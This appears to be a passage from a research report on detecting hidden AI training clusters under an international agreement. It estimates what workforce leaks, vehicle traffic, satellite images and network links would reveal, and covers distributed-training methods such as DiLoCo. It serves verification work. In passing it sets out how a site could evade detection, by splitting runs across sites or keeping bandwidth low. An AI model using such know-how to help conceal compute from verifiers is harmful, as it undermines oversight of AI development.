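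With rotating crews, half the staff would be at the site while the other half were at home. The owner would need about 100 beds for operators, perhaps 20 more for cooks and cleaners, and no school. If the crews changed every two weeks, one airliner could make each exchange. Two buses could carry the day shift between the dormitory and the data center.

For decades, the US Air Force has flown workers from Las Vegas to its test site at Groom Lake, Nevada. Aviation enthusiasts have long tracked the planes, which they call Janet. Such flights show that people still work at a remote site, but they don't show what those people do there.

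At the peak of construction, the builders' camp would need some 1,500 beds, at least twelve times as many as a rotating operating crew and its support staff. Repeated satellite images could show the camp appear, fill up and shrink. The buildings still in use would then give a rough idea of how many people had stayed.

Housing for workers can appear before a secret facility starts operating. The US Army built Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as a closed town during the Second World War for people who worked on enriching uranium for the atomic bomb. Builders were putting up houses there in 1943, before the main enrichment plant began regular production in early 1944. The Army first planned for about 13,000 residents, but some 75,000 lived there by 1945.

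Enrichment at Oak Ridge needed thousands of operators, so the town's growth revealed a large and expanding workforce. An AI cluster does not need that many, and a settlement of 400 people would be less than a hundredth the size of wartime Oak Ridge. Housing would therefore reveal much less about a cluster's operation than it did about Oak Ridge's. In both cases, most of the homes have to be built before the site can run.

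### People as sources

Someone who has worked inside the facility can reveal details that a satellite cannot, such as the number of chips, their purpose and whether the owner has declared them. Baker and colleagues propose three ways to get information from the workforce: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. They consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to implement. Interviews can expose inconsistencies between employees' accounts, but they are less useful if accomplices lie well. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources without the other state's consent, but may struggle to convince third parties of what they learn.

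Sources may also emerge before construction begins. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) describes how technology companies ask landowners and officials to sign secrecy agreements. One landowner, Grosser, refused to sign or to sell the family farm, then spoke to reporters. Five months after the refusal, Mason County officials disclosed that a developer was considering the area for a data center.

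Such agreements are common for ordinary commercial sites, so they are poor evidence of a treaty violation, but a verifier can use them to identify people to interview. Neighbors are another possible source. Residents near Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, complained to The Indiana Citizen about construction workers speeding past their homes and leaving litter.

#### Job advertisements and professional profiles

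Job advertisements can reveal a lot about openly operated sites. Amazon advertised for a construction manager and named New Carlisle as the location, which points to building work there. Amazon Web Services sought technicians for a 12-month training program at New Carlisle and mentioned round-the-clock operation, which is evidence of a continuing need for operators.

*AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes monitoring online job boards and combining the results with permits, customs records and satellite images. Combining these sources is sensible because a single advertisement for a data center technician looks like thousands of others. A cluster of advertisements for high-voltage electricians, cooling engineers and accelerator technicians in a region with no known data center would be much more informative.

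Skilled workers are scarce, which makes recruitment harder to keep secret. In a 2024 Uptime Institute survey cited by Quartz, 51 percent of data center operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates. The owner of a hidden site would probably hire some people away from known sites, and their former colleagues might notice. A state could instead assign military engineers, whose movements leave fewer public records.

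Professional profiles can give a minimum headcount. Oligarch Watch's *Imported talent, local pollution* (2026) searched LinkedIn and other online sources for employees at xAI's Memphis facility and found 99. It also found 44 open positions there, 25 of them in data center operations. The local chamber of commerce had promised 500 jobs.

The workforce was probably larger than 99, since some employees have no online profile and contractors usually name their own firm as their employer. A verifier looking for a hidden site would learn almost nothing from a count of zero, but a few profiles that mention a large accelerator cluster in an unexpected place would be useful leads.

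#### Phone and fitness data

Phones and fitness trackers can reveal where people work and sleep. In November 2017 the exercise app Strava published a world map of its users' routes. Two months later, an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, noticed that the map outlined military bases in Afghanistan and Syria, where few other people used the app.

Location data can distinguish a construction camp from a working site if it shows the same people returning for years. But a foreign verifier may have no legal access to this data, and secure workplaces often ban personal devices, so a lack of signals is weak evidence that a building is empty.

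### How many person-years builders and operators add

By a simple count of person-years, construction looks ten times as exposed to leaks as operation. If 5,000 builders worked for two years, they would put in 10,000 person-years, while 200 operators would put in 1,000 over five years.

But 5,000 builders is far too many for a site the size of the reference facility. Data center companies told JLARC that about 1,500 people work on one building at the peak and that construction takes 12 to 18 months. Even if all 1,500 stayed for 18 months, their work would total only 2,250 person-years. Microsoft estimates 12.1 million working hours, or about 6,000 person-years at 2,000 hours a year, for its new Wisconsin data centers, which are much larger.

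During construction, the builders add only about twice as many person-years as the operators add in five years of operation. The gap grows after the builders leave, because they still remember the site. Microsoft counted nearly 10,000 construction workers at Mount Pleasant over two years, more than three times the peak workforce. Scaling that count by power gives about 4,000 builders for the reference facility. Over the five years of operation, those former builders would add 20,000 person-years, twenty times as many as the operators.

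That comparison assumes that every builder knows what the site is for. Someone who poured concrete for a month may know only that they worked on a large industrial building. If one builder in ten understood the site's purpose, the former builders would add 2,000 person-years, still twice the operators' total. But the operators would know much more about the computers and could say whether they were still running.

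### Grimes's model of leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a way to turn these numbers into probabilities. The model assumes that every person who knows a secret has the same small chance, *p*, of revealing it in a year. If *N* people know, the rate at which the secret leaks is

φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

and the probability of at least one leak in *t* years is

*L* = 1 − e^(−φ*t*)

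Grimes estimated *p* from three exposed secrets: internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from men with syphilis, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. For each one, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached 50 percent by the time it happened. The NSA had about 30,000 employees, and exposure took six years. Solving the equations gives

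*p* = 1 − (1 − ln 2 ÷ 6)^(1 ÷ 30,000) = 4.09 × 10⁻⁶

or about four leaks per million people a year. The Tuskegee case gives nearly the same result. The FBI case, with 500 people and six years, gives 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, about 60 times as high. The table applies both values to the reference facility.

| Group | Person-years | Leak probability at 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ | Leak probability at 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
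| 5,000 builders for 2 years | 10,000 | 4% | 76% |
| 1,500 builders for 18 months | 2,250 | 0.9% | 37% |
| 200 operators for 5 years | 1,000 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 4,000 former builders for 5 years | 20,000 | 8% | 96% |

The chance that an operator would talk within five years is close to zero at the lower value and about one in five at the higher one. The model can't be used to determine which value is closer to the truth, but under either, former builders are a more likely source for a verifier than operators.

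#### Objections and replies

The low value of *p* depends on counting every NSA employee as someone who knew about the surveillance program. Grimes acknowledges that far fewer probably did, and chose the high number to favor the people keeping the secret. If only 300 knew, *p* would be about 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, and the probability of a leak from 200 operators in five years would rise from 0.4 to 32 percent. It is inconsistent to estimate *p* from a whole agency and then apply it only to the staff of one site, nearly all of whom know about the computers.

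Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only secrets that came out. Nobody knows how many others have stayed secret, and including them would lower the estimate. Grimes anticipated this criticism and argued that his generous headcounts more than offset this bias. That is plausible for the NSA, but three very different cases are too few to show that the two errors cancel out.

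After mathematical criticism, Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the original equation, which gave wrong results when the number of people changed over time, for example as they died. It replaced the product φ*t* with a sum of the leak rate over the whole period. The calculations above are unaffected because each group stays the same size. mjrobbins (2016), a reader commenting on the original paper, argued that its conclusions survived only because Grimes had tested the model on too narrow a set of cases. The magazine Little Atoms agreed that the error made little difference to the conclusions, but called the model a standard probability curve with improbable assumptions.

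One of those assumptions is that people leak independently and at the same rate. But a dispute over pay or a change of government could prompt several people to talk at once. A vetted engineer whose family lives in a closed settlement also faces different risks from a contractor who has moved on to another job, though multiplying person-years by one value of *p* treats them the same.

Hagen also disputes the assumption that any leak exposes a secret. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, described the company's cooperation with the NSA in 2006, seven years before Edward Snowden provided documents that people could not easily dismiss. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded in 1972.

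This objection matters less to a verifier than to the public. A verifier needs only a leak specific enough to justify a satellite image or a request for inspection, even if it doesn't convince everyone. An electrician who could name the nearest road and describe the cooling equipment would be enough to start with, provided the account reached someone looking for the site.

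## How much vehicle traffic would an observer see?

Once running, the reference facility would produce about 350 vehicle trips on a weekday, counting each entry or exit as one trip. Staff driving to and from work would make about 85 percent of them. During construction, the daily total could pass 3,000. An observer would notice the commuters within a few days but could miss a weekly truck of spare parts for years.

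### The trips added up

The table assumes that 200 employees drive alone and work eight-hour shifts, with the same split between day staff and round-the-clock posts as in the illustrative roster. About 150 of them would arrive on a weekday and 75 on a Saturday or Sunday. The numbers for contractors, vans and waste are guesses. The rest follow from the quantities of parts, fluids and fuel.

| Flow | Trips per weekday | Trips per week |
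|---|---|---|
| Staff commuting | 300 | 1,800 |
| Visiting contractors, 20 vehicles a weekday | 40 | 200 |
| Food, parcels and supplies, 5 vans a weekday | 10 | 50 |
| Waste, 3 trucks a week | about 1 | 6 |
| Replacement parts, one small truck a week | under 1 | 2 |
| Coolant, water top-ups and diesel for generator tests, about 10 tankers a year | under 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total | about 350 | about 2,060 |
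| Extra if delivered diesel supplies all the power, 30 tankers a day | 60 | 420 |
| Extra if tankers supply evaporative cooling, 160 a day | 320 | 2,240 |

Burning delivered diesel would increase the number of vehicles by only a sixth, so commuters would still outnumber tankers. But heavy truck trips would rise from about 8 a week to more than 400. If the crew lived on site, there would be no commuters on the public road, and fuel deliveries would become the largest source of traffic.

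Server upgrades add to this traffic. Kittelson & Associates' *Why Data Centers Don't Fit Standard Traffic Assumptions*, written by traffic engineers, cites a 2025 survey in which 44 percent of organizations replaced their servers every three years or sooner. It adds that operators may stagger the work. If the reference facility spread an upgrade over three years, removing the old servers and delivering new ones would add only four or five trucks a week.

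### Traffic at real data centers

The best measurements come from the gates of six Amazon Web Services campuses in Virginia. *AWS Data Center Trip Generation Assessment* (Young 2023) used a year of card-reader records, with separate readers for cars and trucks. Together, the campuses had 510 employees and 2,162 trips on an average weekday, or 4.2 trips per employee. Trucks made 5 percent of the trips, between 5 and 36 a day at each campus.

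An employee who only commutes makes two trips a day. The other trips must come from contractors, visitors, deliveries and people who go out during their shift, so the table's allowance for visitors is probably too low for a site near a town. Its allowance for trucks may also be too low. At Amazon's rates, the reference facility would have 20 to 40 truck trips a day instead of 8 a week. Those rates could be unusually high, though, if Amazon was installing new servers at some campuses or if contractors' trucks used the truck readers.

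Traffic is also a poor guide to workforce size. Trips per employee ranged from 2.9 at one campus to 5.8 at another, so an observer who counted 400 trips a day could conclude only that the site had roughly 70 to 140 staff.

Planners usually rely on standard rates from the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE), which give average trips per unit of floor area. The 11th edition of its manual gives data centers a rate of 0.99 daily trips per 1,000 square feet, based on only two sites. Young found 0.75. Kimley-Horn's *Project Atlas Data Center Campus Development Transportation Impact Study* (2025) used the 12th edition to forecast 3,865 daily trips for a 5.3-million-square-foot campus in Pennsylvania, or 0.73 per 1,000 square feet.

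Sun and Farmakidis (2026), in *Brooklyn Data Centre Traffic Impact Assessment*, instead based their forecast on the expected workforce of a planned site in Melbourne, Australia, with a capacity of up to 250 megawatts. They predicted 364 trips a day, 5 percent of them by heavy vehicles. More than half of the trips come from an assumption that 100 visitors will arrive each day.

The next table applies each rate to the reference facility, with 200 staff and the 500,000 square feet of one building at Abilene.

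| Basis of the estimate | Trips per weekday |
|---|---|
| Flows added up above | 350 |
| Young, by number of employees | 850 |
| Young, by floor area | 375 |
| ITE, 11th edition, by floor area | 495 |
| ITE, 12th edition, by floor area | 365 |
| Sun and Farmakidis, by power | 220 |

Floor area is becoming a less reliable way to estimate traffic because AI data centers fit more power into the same space. Related Digital's *Saline Township* describes a site in Michigan for OpenAI and Oracle with over 1,000 megawatts in three buildings of 550,000 square feet each. At that density, the reference facility would need about 250,000 square feet, and the 12th-edition rate would give only 180 trips a day. Amazon and the Melbourne developer commissioned the studies of their own sites, and both benefit from low traffic figures.

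An observer may find no traffic study for a data center, because the site may generate too little traffic to require one. Stafford County, Virginia, requires a study only for developments that would generate at least 1,000 trips a day. *Trip Generation Assessment* forecasts 383 trips a day for a 510,000-square-foot Amazon data center there, so that site did not need one.

### Traffic during construction

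S&P Global's *Data centers pulling on already shrinking pool of US truck capacity* (2026) quotes the freight analyst Dean Croke, who estimates that each gigawatt of new US data center capacity takes 100,000 truckloads. At that rate, the reference facility would need 15,000 truckloads, an average of 38 every weekday for 18 months. Its original 12,500 servers would fill only about 480 of them, or 3 percent. If all 1,500 builders drove alone, they would add 3,000 trips a day at the peak.

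The Michigan site would also have more traffic during construction than after opening. *Saline Township Data Center Largest Construction Project in Michigan* (Buck, 2026) reports more than 2,500 tradespeople at work in July, who could make 5,000 trips a day. Oracle's *Saline Township, Michigan Data Center* forecasts 450 permanent jobs. After opening, the site would have about 1,200 trips a day by the 12th-edition rate, or 1,900 at Amazon's rate per employee.

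In WXYZ's *Saline residents demand relief from gravel truck traffic*, residents complain about hundreds of trucks a day passing through their downtown. The State of Michigan's *Whitmer Submits Public Comment in Support of Stargate Project* (2025) had cited a traffic study that predicted minimal effects on local traffic. Both could be right, because such studies normally assess the finished site, according to Kittelson & Associates. Eno Center for Transportation's *Data Centers and Transportation Policy* also says that most data center traffic comes from construction, and that a working data center generates much less traffic than housing or shops of similar size would.

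Deliveries to a single site drop once its halls are full of servers. One trucking executive told S&P Global that after construction "the freight mix changes, but the volume does not disappear," but she was describing the whole industry, in which builders keep finishing sites and filling them.

Construction also needs unusual vehicles. Sun and Farmakidis expect trucks 40 to 48 meters long to bring large equipment such as substation parts to the Melbourne site, and each would need a permit. The finished data center would receive only ordinary trucks, which don't need permits.

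### What satellites, sensors and phones can record

A car covers about nine pixels by four in a photograph with 50-centimeter resolution, so software or a patient analyst can count the cars in a full parking lot. Europe's free Sentinel-2 images cover most land every five days, but a car is smaller than one of their 10-meter pixels. Commercial satellite fleets can take sharp photographs of a chosen place about once a day if a customer orders them. The Federation of American Scientists says a recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, and clouds can hide the site in any image.

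Most of these satellites pass over in the late morning. They would photograph about 100 cars at the reference facility but would miss the 25 or so that stay overnight. Aircraft can take sharper pictures at other hours, though Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a state can keep aircraft out of its airspace.

Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and the sharpest ones show parked vehicles as bright spots. They can also detect the tracks of a vehicle that has left. Analysts compare the echoes from two passes along the same orbit, and ground that a truck disturbed between passes no longer matches. The method can show tracks on dirt but not on asphalt, and rain or blowing sand can change the whole scene.

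Road sensors count every vehicle and can sort vehicles by the number and spacing of their axles, but someone has to install the sensors beside the right road. Phone location data covers a wider area. If a data broker had records for 5 percent of phones, about 10 of the 200 employees would appear in them, enough to suggest when shifts begin and whether people work on Sundays. Such records would reveal little about deliveries.

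### How many observations are enough?

Suppose a verifier suspects a building that its owner says is disused. If chance visits bring a few dozen cars to the parking lot on one day in ten, a single photograph of those cars proves little. The probability that three photographs taken weeks apart would all show this by chance is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Three photographs from the same week would be much weaker evidence, because one event could explain them all.

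It is harder to detect extra cars in a lot that is already busy. A standard approximation gives the number of observations needed both before and after a change:

*n* = 16 × (*s* ÷ *d*)²

Here *s* is the usual day-to-day variation (the standard deviation) and *d* is the size of the change. That many photographs gives an 80 percent chance of noticing a real change and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If the count in a lot with 100 cars typically varies by 20 from day to day, detecting 36 more cars takes five photographs before the change and five after. Detecting 10 more cars takes 64 photographs before and 64 after.

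A truck that comes once a week is much harder to photograph. If it stays for one hour in a 50-hour working week, a photograph taken at a random time during working hours has a 2 percent chance of including it. The verifier would need 149 photographs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹). Distinguishing one truck a week from two would take roughly 400. If cloud spoiled half of all daily images, collecting 400 clear ones would take more than two years. At $1,000 per clear image, they would cost $400,000.

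During construction, by contrast, if 38 trucks came each day and each stayed for an hour, almost four would be on the site on average at any moment of a ten-hour working day. A single photograph taken during those hours would have a 98 percent chance of showing at least one.

Radar is more likely to catch the weekly truck because comparing two passes can reveal traffic from any time between them. Germany's TerraSAR-X satellite repeats its orbit every 11 days. If trucks come at random, once a week on average, there is a 79 percent chance that at least one arrives in that time. Radar would detect it only if it crossed bare ground that nobody else uses.

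How well a road sensor can detect a facility's traffic depends on the other traffic on the road. Hughart and Hippenstiel (2023), in *Tower Road Traffic Volume Forecast*, counted vehicles for a week on a rural road near a planned data center in Oregon. Daily totals ranged from 1,587 to 1,894 on weekdays and fell to 962 on Saturday and 537 on Sunday. The weekday standard deviation was about 120, three times what random arrivals alone would produce. By the formula, a sensor there could detect 300 extra commuting trips by counting for about three weekdays before the change and three after.

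The same sensor could not detect one extra truck a week. Five-axle trucks, the class that includes the standard American tractor-trailer, averaged 30 a day with a standard deviation of about 13. A weekly truck adds 0.4 trips per weekday, and detecting that increase would take about 60 years of counting before the change and another 60 after. On a private road with no other traffic, a sensor would record the truck on its first visit.

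### Look-alikes on the road

A warehouse can have almost as much traffic as a data center. The Melbourne project would replace part of a distribution center, where surveyors counted 424 vehicles a day at the entrances on one street. The forecast for the data center is 364. But heavy vehicles made 40 percent of the warehouse's trips. The standard rate for warehouses had predicted 1,650 trips, about four times the count. Some of that gap may come from vehicles that used other entrances or came at night, but it suggests that comparing a site's total traffic with a planner's average could misidentify the site.

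The mix of vehicles is more useful. The table below compares buildings of 500,000 square feet, using Young's rates for data centers and the ITE rates in *Industrial Traffic Typology* (2022) for the others.

| Type of site | Car trips a day | Truck trips a day | Share made by trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | 357 | 19 | 5% |
| Warehouse | 555 | 300 | 35% |
| Factory | 2,150 | 225 | 9% |

An observer near the gate could tell a site where 5 percent of vehicles are trucks from one where 40 percent are by watching 20 vehicles. If the observer called the site a warehouse whenever four or more of the 20 were trucks, they would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time in either case. The test would be less reliable if trucks arrived in convoys. The Federation of American Scientists treats a large building in photographs as a probable warehouse if it has only trucks or loading areas around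 its edges.

Round-the-clock work is less distinctive. A data center's parking lot never empties, but neither do those at hospitals, power stations and many factories. Traffic on the Oregon road peaked at about 4 a.m. and 4 p.m., which Hughart and Hippenstiel attribute to workers at large dairy farms.

Freight is much more informative when the verifier also knows how much power a site uses. An aluminum smelter drawing 150 megawatts would make about 260 tonnes of metal a day and need some 600 tonnes of raw materials, enough to fill 34 trucks or a freight train. The reference facility receives less than a tonne of electronic parts a week. A copper mine with the same power demand might crush over 100,000 tonnes of rock a day, and satellite images would show its pits and waste heaps growing. A barracks has few commuters and regular food deliveries, like a data center with a resident crew, but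 it normally needs only a few megawatts.

Suppose that nine in ten hidden facilities, and one in ten other sites with the same power demand, combine night shifts with very little freight. That pattern would then have a likelihood ratio of 9. If the verifier did not know the power demand, the ratio would be close to 1, because many small workplaces have a few dozen cars and hardly any trucks. Even if the verifier knew the power demand, ordinary data centers and cryptocurrency mines would fit the pattern.

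## What network links does the site need, and can they be noticed?

A facility that trains models at a single site needs very little outside bandwidth. Over a link of 10 gigabits per second (Gbps), a dataset of 100 terabytes arrives in about 22 hours, and a finished model of one terabyte leaves in about 13 minutes. Network traffic is therefore a weak way to find such a site, though it becomes more useful if the site serves many users or shares a training run with other sites.

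### Traffic inside the site and across its boundary

The accelerators exchange large amounts of data with each other. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts the combined capacity of an NVL72 rack's network ports at 28,800 Gbps, or 400 Gbps per accelerator. At that rate, the reference facility's internal network would have a capacity of 40 million Gbps, 200 times that of the transatlantic cable MAREA. This traffic stays on cables inside the site, so an outside observer could notice it only indirectly, through the regular fluctuations it causes in the site's power demand.

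Training data crosses the boundary on its way in, and the finished model crosses it on the way out. A byte is eight bits, so the transfer times are:

100 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 80,000 seconds, or 22 hours

10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds, or 13 minutes

These sizes are realistic for a large language model. Epoch AI reports that Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, which has 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns), on over 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). At about four bytes per token, that is 120 terabytes, which would take 27 hours to transfer. The model itself, at two bytes per parameter, would take 53 minutes. Video needs far more space, and a 10-petabyte collection would take 93 days over the same link, or nine days at 100 Gbps.

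Moving 100 terabytes over a 100-day training run takes an average of 93 megabits per second, which many home fiber connections can carry. The site could also exchange data only briefly, perhaps for a day before each run and an hour after it. A verifier who sees almost no traffic at a building therefore can't rule out a cluster there.

Low traffic helps rule out a commercial data center. One that draws 150 megawatts normally has many customers and cables from several telecom companies. A site that uses that much power but has only one modest link is more likely to be a training cluster, a cryptocurrency mine or a factory.

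### Activities that need more bandwidth

Serving users can need much more bandwidth than training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) assumes that each accelerator generates up to 2,000 tokens a second and that a chatbot service adds about 200 bytes of packaging to every token. With 100,000 accelerators, the packaging would take up 320 Gbps and the text itself only 6.4 Gbps. The packaging alone would fill more than three 100 Gbps links, a typical size at the edge of a data center, but this is a worst case because a service can put several tokens in one message. Users normally connect to a provider's public servers, which may be far from the accelerators, so their traffic is better evidence of who runs the service than of where the cluster is.

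Staff who work remotely add little traffic. If 500 researchers each used 2 megabits per second, they would need 1 gigabit per second in total. But this traffic would appear every working day and would rise and fall with office hours.

Some training also uses data generated outside the site. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. The site can generate all the attempts itself, or it can use outside computers that regularly receive new copies of the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 outside computers generated attempts for a model with 32 billion parameters. They used four times as much computing as the training itself. These computers can use a model that is a few updates old, so their links don't need to be fast.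 Sending a one-terabyte model to one other site every hour would take 2.2 Gbps on average. A model that practices on live websites would need a constant connection, and the owners of those websites might notice its visits.

### One training run at several sites

The conventional way to split a training run across sites is to give each site a full copy of the model and a different share of the data. After each step, the sites exchange the changes they calculated, combine them and continue from the same updated model. Each exchange is about as large as the model itself, and a long run can have more than a million steps.

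Epoch AI calculated the network capacity needed for a 10,000-megawatt training run split across 23 sites in the eastern United States. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and each training step would take about five seconds. To keep the delay below 5 percent of that time, the sites would have to exchange data within a quarter of a second. This would require 6 million Gbps between neighboring sites, or about 120 pairs of optical fibers. Distance matters much less than capacity, since a signal crosses the whole 4,800-kilometer network in 24 milliseconds.

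A one-terabyte model would need far less. Sending it in a quarter of a second takes 32,000 Gbps, and a single fiber pair with the equipment Epoch AI assumes can carry 51,200 Gbps. Two halves of the reference facility could therefore share a run by the conventional method over one fiber pair in an ordinary cable, though the equipment at each end would be unusual.

Newer methods need much less bandwidth. With Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, each site trains alone for many steps before it exchanges anything. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which no site has to wait for the slowest one. It divides the model into 24 pieces and synchronizes one piece at each step while training continues.

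The table compares published figures. The figure for INTELLECT-1, an earlier project by the developer of INTELLECT-2, is calculated from its model size and the seven minutes each exchange took.

| Training run | Sites | Parameters | Link speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's hypothetical run | 23 | 72 trillion | 6 million Gbps |
| Simulation of the conventional method | 8 | 5 billion | 198 Gbps |
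| Simulation of Decoupled DiLoCo | 8 | 5 billion | 0.84 Gbps |
| Real run with Decoupled DiLoCo | Four US regions | 12 billion | 2–5 Gbps |
| INTELLECT-1, a real run over the internet | Several continents | 10 billion | At least 0.2 Gbps |

Both simulations assume that each step takes one second and that the accelerators spend 95 percent of their time calculating. The low figure for Decoupled DiLoCo also depends on compressing each number to four bits, which barely affected the model's quality in tests. Without compression, the link would need 3.3 Gbps.

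The real run is stronger evidence than the simulations. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a post about the work, Douillard (2026) says existing internet connections between data centers can provide 2 to 5 Gbps. Training was more than 20 times faster than with the conventional method, though the paper calls that comparison "somewhat contrived" because Google had not reserved the extra bandwidth the conventional method needs.

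If the bandwidth grows in proportion to the model, one with 500 billion parameters would need 84 Gbps between eight sites, or 17 Gbps if each step took five seconds. A single leased 100 Gbps channel would be enough. This is a big extrapolation, since the model would be about 40 times as large as the one in the real run. But models larger than the one in that run have already trained across long distances. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters at two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Nvidia hid much of the delay by dividing each exchange into chunks and sending them while the accelerators were calculating. *Taming Latency and Bandwidth* (2025) mentions DeepLink, a system that connects clusters in two cities over 1,500 kilometers.

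Splitting a run among several sites may waste some computing. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5, but Douillard and colleagues found no clear loss in models of up to 9 billion parameters. A state might accept a moderate loss anyway. Scher and Thiergart argue that a state set on violating an agreement could easily afford to pay 30 percent more to split a run among 20 sites.

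Volunteers' computers are a less likely substitute for a large hidden site. The largest active volunteer network that Epoch AI found in December 2025 had an effective speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 1/77 of the reference facility's. Epoch AI does not expect such networks to catch up with frontier training this decade.

Splitting a training run across several sites makes each one harder for a verifier to detect, because it draws less power and gives off less heat. But each site also needs a network link that stays in use throughout training. Records of that link would show both ends, so finding one site could lead to the others.

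### Evidence of the links

#### Fiber routes and leased lines

A remote site may need a new fiber cable. Contractors bury it in a narrow trench that can remain visible from the air for months. A long route also needs a small hut every 80 to 100 kilometers, where equipment amplifies the light. The huts need electricity and occasional visits from technicians. Railways, pipelines and rural broadband leave the same traces. A site in a city might need only a few hundred meters of new cable.

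An observer can learn almost nothing about a cable's capacity from its trench. Epoch AI estimates that burying a cable costs about $53,000 per kilometer, while 120 fiber pairs and their casing add only $6,700. A builder therefore has good reason to install spare fibers even when the customer needs only one pair.

Outsiders have noticed large links between openly operated sites. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reported that Google was adding high-bandwidth fiber at a group of sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa. The firm's founder, Dylan Patel, says in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. A hidden site that needed only 100 Gbps would require a far smaller deal.

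Many owners would lease capacity on an existing cable. The telecom company's records would show the customer, the two ends of the line, its capacity and the date it opened. A 100 Gbps line to an isolated industrial building would be worth investigating, although universities, banks and ordinary data centers also lease such lines. A foreign verifier would need the company's cooperation to see the records.

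#### Addresses and traffic patterns

Internet routing records are much easier to obtain. Networks announce which blocks of internet addresses they can reach, and public archives such as RouteViews store the announcements. Registries list the organization that holds each block. A new network in a region with no known data center could be a lead. But a private line between two buildings never appears in these records, and a site can use addresses that belong to its internet provider. Even when an address is visible, its location is often known only to the nearest city.

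Encryption normally hides what a message contains, but not its size, timing or destination. During the INTELLECT-1 training run, the computers worked independently for about 38 minutes and then exchanged data for seven, so traffic peaked every 45 minutes. Training with Decoupled DiLoCo would instead produce a fairly steady flow in both directions, day and night. Backups between data centers can produce either pattern. The telecom operator is best placed to record these flows. Without its help, a verifier would have to tap the cable or a network along the route.

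#### Radio and satellite links

A verifier can detect radio links without an operator's help. Microwave links need towers in sight of each other, usually no more than about 50 kilometers apart, and sharp photographs can show the dishes on them. Satellite links are slower than fiber but could still supply a training site with data. At 200 megabits per second, 100 terabytes would arrive in 46 days. The signal from a geostationary satellite can cover a whole region, so anyone there with a suitable antenna can record it. If the signal is encrypted, the verifier may be able to analyze only the volume and timing of the traffic, and usually needs the satellite operator's records to identify the customer. Mines, ships and military bases use the same kinds of links.

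#### Compromised networks

Intelligence services can sometimes get telecom records or traffic by breaking into a network. In 2013, *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA and its British counterpart had copied data from the private links between Google's data centers and between Yahoo's. In 2024, US officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese state had broken into several American telecom companies and stolen customers' call records.

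Even without knowing where the site is, an intelligence service could hack a ministry, a contractor or an AI company's offices and look for leases, floor plans or repair requests. These documents could prove more than any traffic pattern, because they may describe the site's purpose.

It is hard to say how often this would succeed. Scher and Thiergart rate cyber espionage as a moderately feasible way to learn what a secret AI project's models can do, after one to three years of preparation. Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of human, cyber and signals intelligence as unclear. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, only two of which include cyber or signals intelligence among their methods for detecting hidden capacity. Interest may be somewhat wider, since the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*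 (2025) relies on signals collection as well as satellite images. The draft borrows wording from a missile defense treaty that barred each side from interfering with the other's technical means of verification.

| Evidence | Does it need a telecom operator's cooperation? | Typical look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| New trenches and amplifier huts | No, except to learn who uses the fibers | Railways, pipelines, rural broadband |
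| Leased capacity | Yes | Banks, universities, ordinary data centers |
| Internet addresses and routing records | No | Any organization with its own network |
| Volume and timing of encrypted traffic | Yes, unless the verifier can tap the route | Backups between data centers |
| Radio and satellite links | No, except to identify the customer | Mines, ships, military bases |
| Documents from compromised networks | No | Few, if the documents describe the site |

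### Monitoring the cables of a declared site

Unlike a secret site, a declared site has a known location, and inspectors can install equipment there to check its cables. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that intercepts all traffic entering and leaving a data center and calculates a hash of it, a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. An auditor keeps the hashes and can later ask the owner to submit the original data to a secure facility, which checks whether the site's declared work accounts for it. The design still needs testing on real equipment, and it works only if inspectors can rule out any other connection. Baker and colleagues also describe taps on the links between accelerators, which would cover internal traffic.

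Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting bandwidth instead. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections but an external link just large enough for the text it generates. At the rates Cankaya and colleagues assume, that link would need at most about 0.4 Gbps. Training even a 5-billion-parameter model across eight sites with the conventional method would need nearly 500 times that bandwidth. Decoupled DiLoCo would need only 0.17 Gbps for the same model if each step took five seconds. The limit is therefore less reliable for small models than it was when Scher and Thiergart proposed it in 2024.

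None of these measures is meant to find an unknown site, and Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave undeclared computing out of their scope. Traffic records from a declared site could still provide a lead if they showed large, regular exchanges with a destination that the declared site's owner could not explain.

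## What gave away secret nuclear plants, construction or operation?

The public record covers at least six secret uranium enrichment plants, and none of the first known clues came from a plant's operation. Three probably came from people, one came from construction, and one came from the owner showing the plant to foreign visitors. Governments have not fully explained what they first noticed about the remaining plant, Fordow in Iran, but they identified it more than two years before it began enriching uranium.

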